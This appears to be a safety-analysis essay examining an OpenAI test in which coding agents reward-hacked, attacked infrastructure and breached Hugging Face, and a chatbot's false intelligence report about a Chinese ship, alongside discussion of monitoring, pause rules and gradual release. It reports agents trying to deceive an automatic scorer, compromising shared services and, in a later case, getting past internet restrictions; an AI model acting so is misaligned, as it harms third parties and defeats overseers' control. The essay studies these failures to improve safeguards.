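OpenAI has since put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls and is restricting or replacing the shared services. It had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in coding agents, and has now extended that monitoring to research training and tests. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about an incident it had already studied, and the number of false alarms matters too. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did reach people, so an additional alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

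A new rule about severe alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This would reverse the default in June, when the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause or restart work after such an incident. Some of these changes were still plans in August, and in September another agent got past the company's internet restrictions.

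Most of this account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have checked only part of it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up such a check. In STPA's terms, the agents acted on an incorrect process model.

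This difference affects the remedy. If the agents were looking for solutions, OpenAI could partly protect itself by keeping the solutions off the internet. That would do little to stop agents that were trying to deceive a scorer. Removing the impossible tasks seems more promising in that case.

### Had anyone asked about this beforehand?

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, was a well-known hazard before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem and cites its own work on it from a decade ago. The form it took in the attack was less familiar. OpenAI believes this was the first time a group of automated agents had carried out an unauthorised attack together, and one of the outside investigators titled a personal post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

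Analysts using a standard method would probably have asked the right questions without having to predict the attack or judge how clever the agents were. A data-flow diagram would have shown the package store as a place where every agent could leave data for the others. An analyst using STPA would have asked when "stop the test" might come too late, and what the person responsible would need to know.

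There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI asked these questions in this form. OpenAI describes existing security tests and red-teaming but no systematic hazard analysis of the test environment. It may have done one without mentioning it.

The timing of such an analysis would have mattered as much as the method. A company that analyses only the models it plans to release would have skipped this research model. ExploitGym was meant to help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needed, so the harm occurred during the testing that normally comes before a sign-off. A dangerous test needs its own sign-off because it is also a use of the model.

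OpenAI's later experiments also show how much a model's behaviour depends on the system around it. In the company's own preliminary results, running ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would leave about seven of the 700 attacking agents, and one agent's discovery could be enough for a breach.

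### A false report about a Chinese ship

The second case comes from an organisation that uses AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The organisation has published nothing about it, so the facts are much less certain.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

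Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the basis for some of CNN's claims.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved towards intercepting the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source |
| What the cargo really was, and which chatbot the analyst used | CNN could not find out |

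The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Many outlets repeated the story, but Shostack, writing three days after it appeared, had seen none that added new facts, so the repetition does not make the story better established.

If the account is right, the false assumption was that a report in the standard format had been through the standard checks, and the people who received it treated it as ordinary intelligence. Like the shop's approver when she sees only the agent's summary, they saw a polished conclusion but not how weak the evidence was. The missing constraint might be a rule that nobody acts on a report until a person has checked its main claims against the original evidence. The missing feedback would be a label showing which parts came from AI.

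The analyst could have checked the cargo, and whoever passed the report on could have asked where the identification came from. Some officials did eventually ask. An investigator should find out why they did, since theirs is the only check known to have worked. A rule may have required it, which would mean the military had a safeguard that nearly came too late, or the military may have been lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious.

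The analyst may also have had little time. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. A CAST investigator would look into this pressure before blaming the analyst, because another analyst under the same pressure could make the same mistake.

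The hazard had been public for some time. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, thought people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. The over-reliance prompt on Shostack's wallet card would have fitted the case well, but he published the card in July, after the incident. STPA was already available, and an analyst using it would have asked what feedback a commander needs before ordering an interception.

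Nobody outside the military can tell whether anyone asked. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes the lack of information about which checks the report went through. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI systems and that there is no single standard for checking the systems' output. There is no public account of what the military changed afterwards, so a second report of this kind might get as far as the first one.

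### The problem with hindsight

It is easy to claim that STPA would have caught both cases, partly because STPA produces so many scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues began with about 250 for one coding agent. If each scenario were worded loosely enough to have an independent 2 per cent chance of seeming to fit any given incident, the chance that at least one of the 250 would seem to fit would be more than 99 per cent. With a list of 20, it would be about 33 per cent.

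Finding afterwards that an incident matches a scenario is weak evidence for the method. The evidence would be stronger if the analyst had written the scenario down before the incident, described it specifically enough to suggest a safeguard, and ranked it high enough for somebody to act. "Staff rely too much on AI" meets neither of the last two conditions. "The commander cannot tell that a chatbot identified the cargo" is specific enough, but it is much easier to write after reading the news.

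The questions about the package store and the stop command have the same weakness, because anyone who proposes them today already knows where to look. A blind test on the original design would be fairer, especially if the analysts had to name the ten problems they would fix first. But after so much publicity, it would be hard to find analysts who had not heard of the attack.

Hindsight also distorts judgements about people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". That is a reasonable summary, but the staff on call on 27 June did not know what would happen on 11 July. If they had handled 50 similar alerts that year, all harmless, stopping the test every time would have looked like an overreaction. To judge their advice fairly, an investigator would need to know how many such alerts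 there had been.

This defence is weaker for the decision to resume on 7 July. By then OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken control of a service outside their test environments, which was already a clear signal at the time. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### Learning from use

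Some people instead conclude from incidents like these that developers should rely less on prediction and more on careful, gradual use. OpenAI made this case in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), arguing that even extensive testing could not reveal every way people would use or abuse its technology. It called learning from real-world use "a critical component" of making AI systems safer. It released new systems to a small group first and then to more and more people.

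The failures of OpenAI's model for long tasks were discovered only in internal use, which is good evidence for the main premise. The refund agent would also fail in ways the shop hadn't foreseen. The shop could spend months imagining what customers might write and still learn more from the first hundred real messages.

The usual reply is that a gradual release is safe only if the losses at each stage are small and reversible, and that somebody has to establish this beforehand. Suppose the shop starts by giving the agent three of its 300 weekly refunds and lowers the agent's limit to €20 per refund. The agent's payments can then cost the shop at most €60 a week, a small price for what it learns. But if the agent has access to every customer's records, any of those three conversations could still leak somebody's address, and the shop could not undo that. It would have to restrict the agent's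 access before the trial began.

Only a few people used OpenAI's research model, all of them inside the company. Hugging Face still suffered losses, because the harm depended on what the agents could reach rather than on how many people used them.

A small trial can also be too short to reveal a rare problem. If the agent makes a particular mistake in 1 of 1,000 refunds, a four-week trial with 12 refunds has about a 1 per cent chance of showing it. At full volume, the mistake would occur roughly every three weeks. The trial will also end before dishonest customers have learned the agent's weaknesses and before the approver has come to trust the agent too much.

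Supporters of gradual release can fairly answer that prior analysis can also miss hazards. OpenAI thought it had limited what the agents could reach, and it was wrong. But planning a trial takes much less analysis than a complete search for hazards. The shop has to ask what the agent could reach if each barrier failed, and which of the resulting losses it could not reverse, but it does not have to predict every mistake.

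The shop also has to decide how it will learn from the trial. Between May and July, OpenAI's staff saw real agents do things that nobody had planned. Supporters of gradual release hope to get this kind of information, but the staff did not use it in time to prevent the attack. Before the shop sends its first three refunds to the agent, it should decide which results would end the trial and who can switch the agent off without asking anyone.
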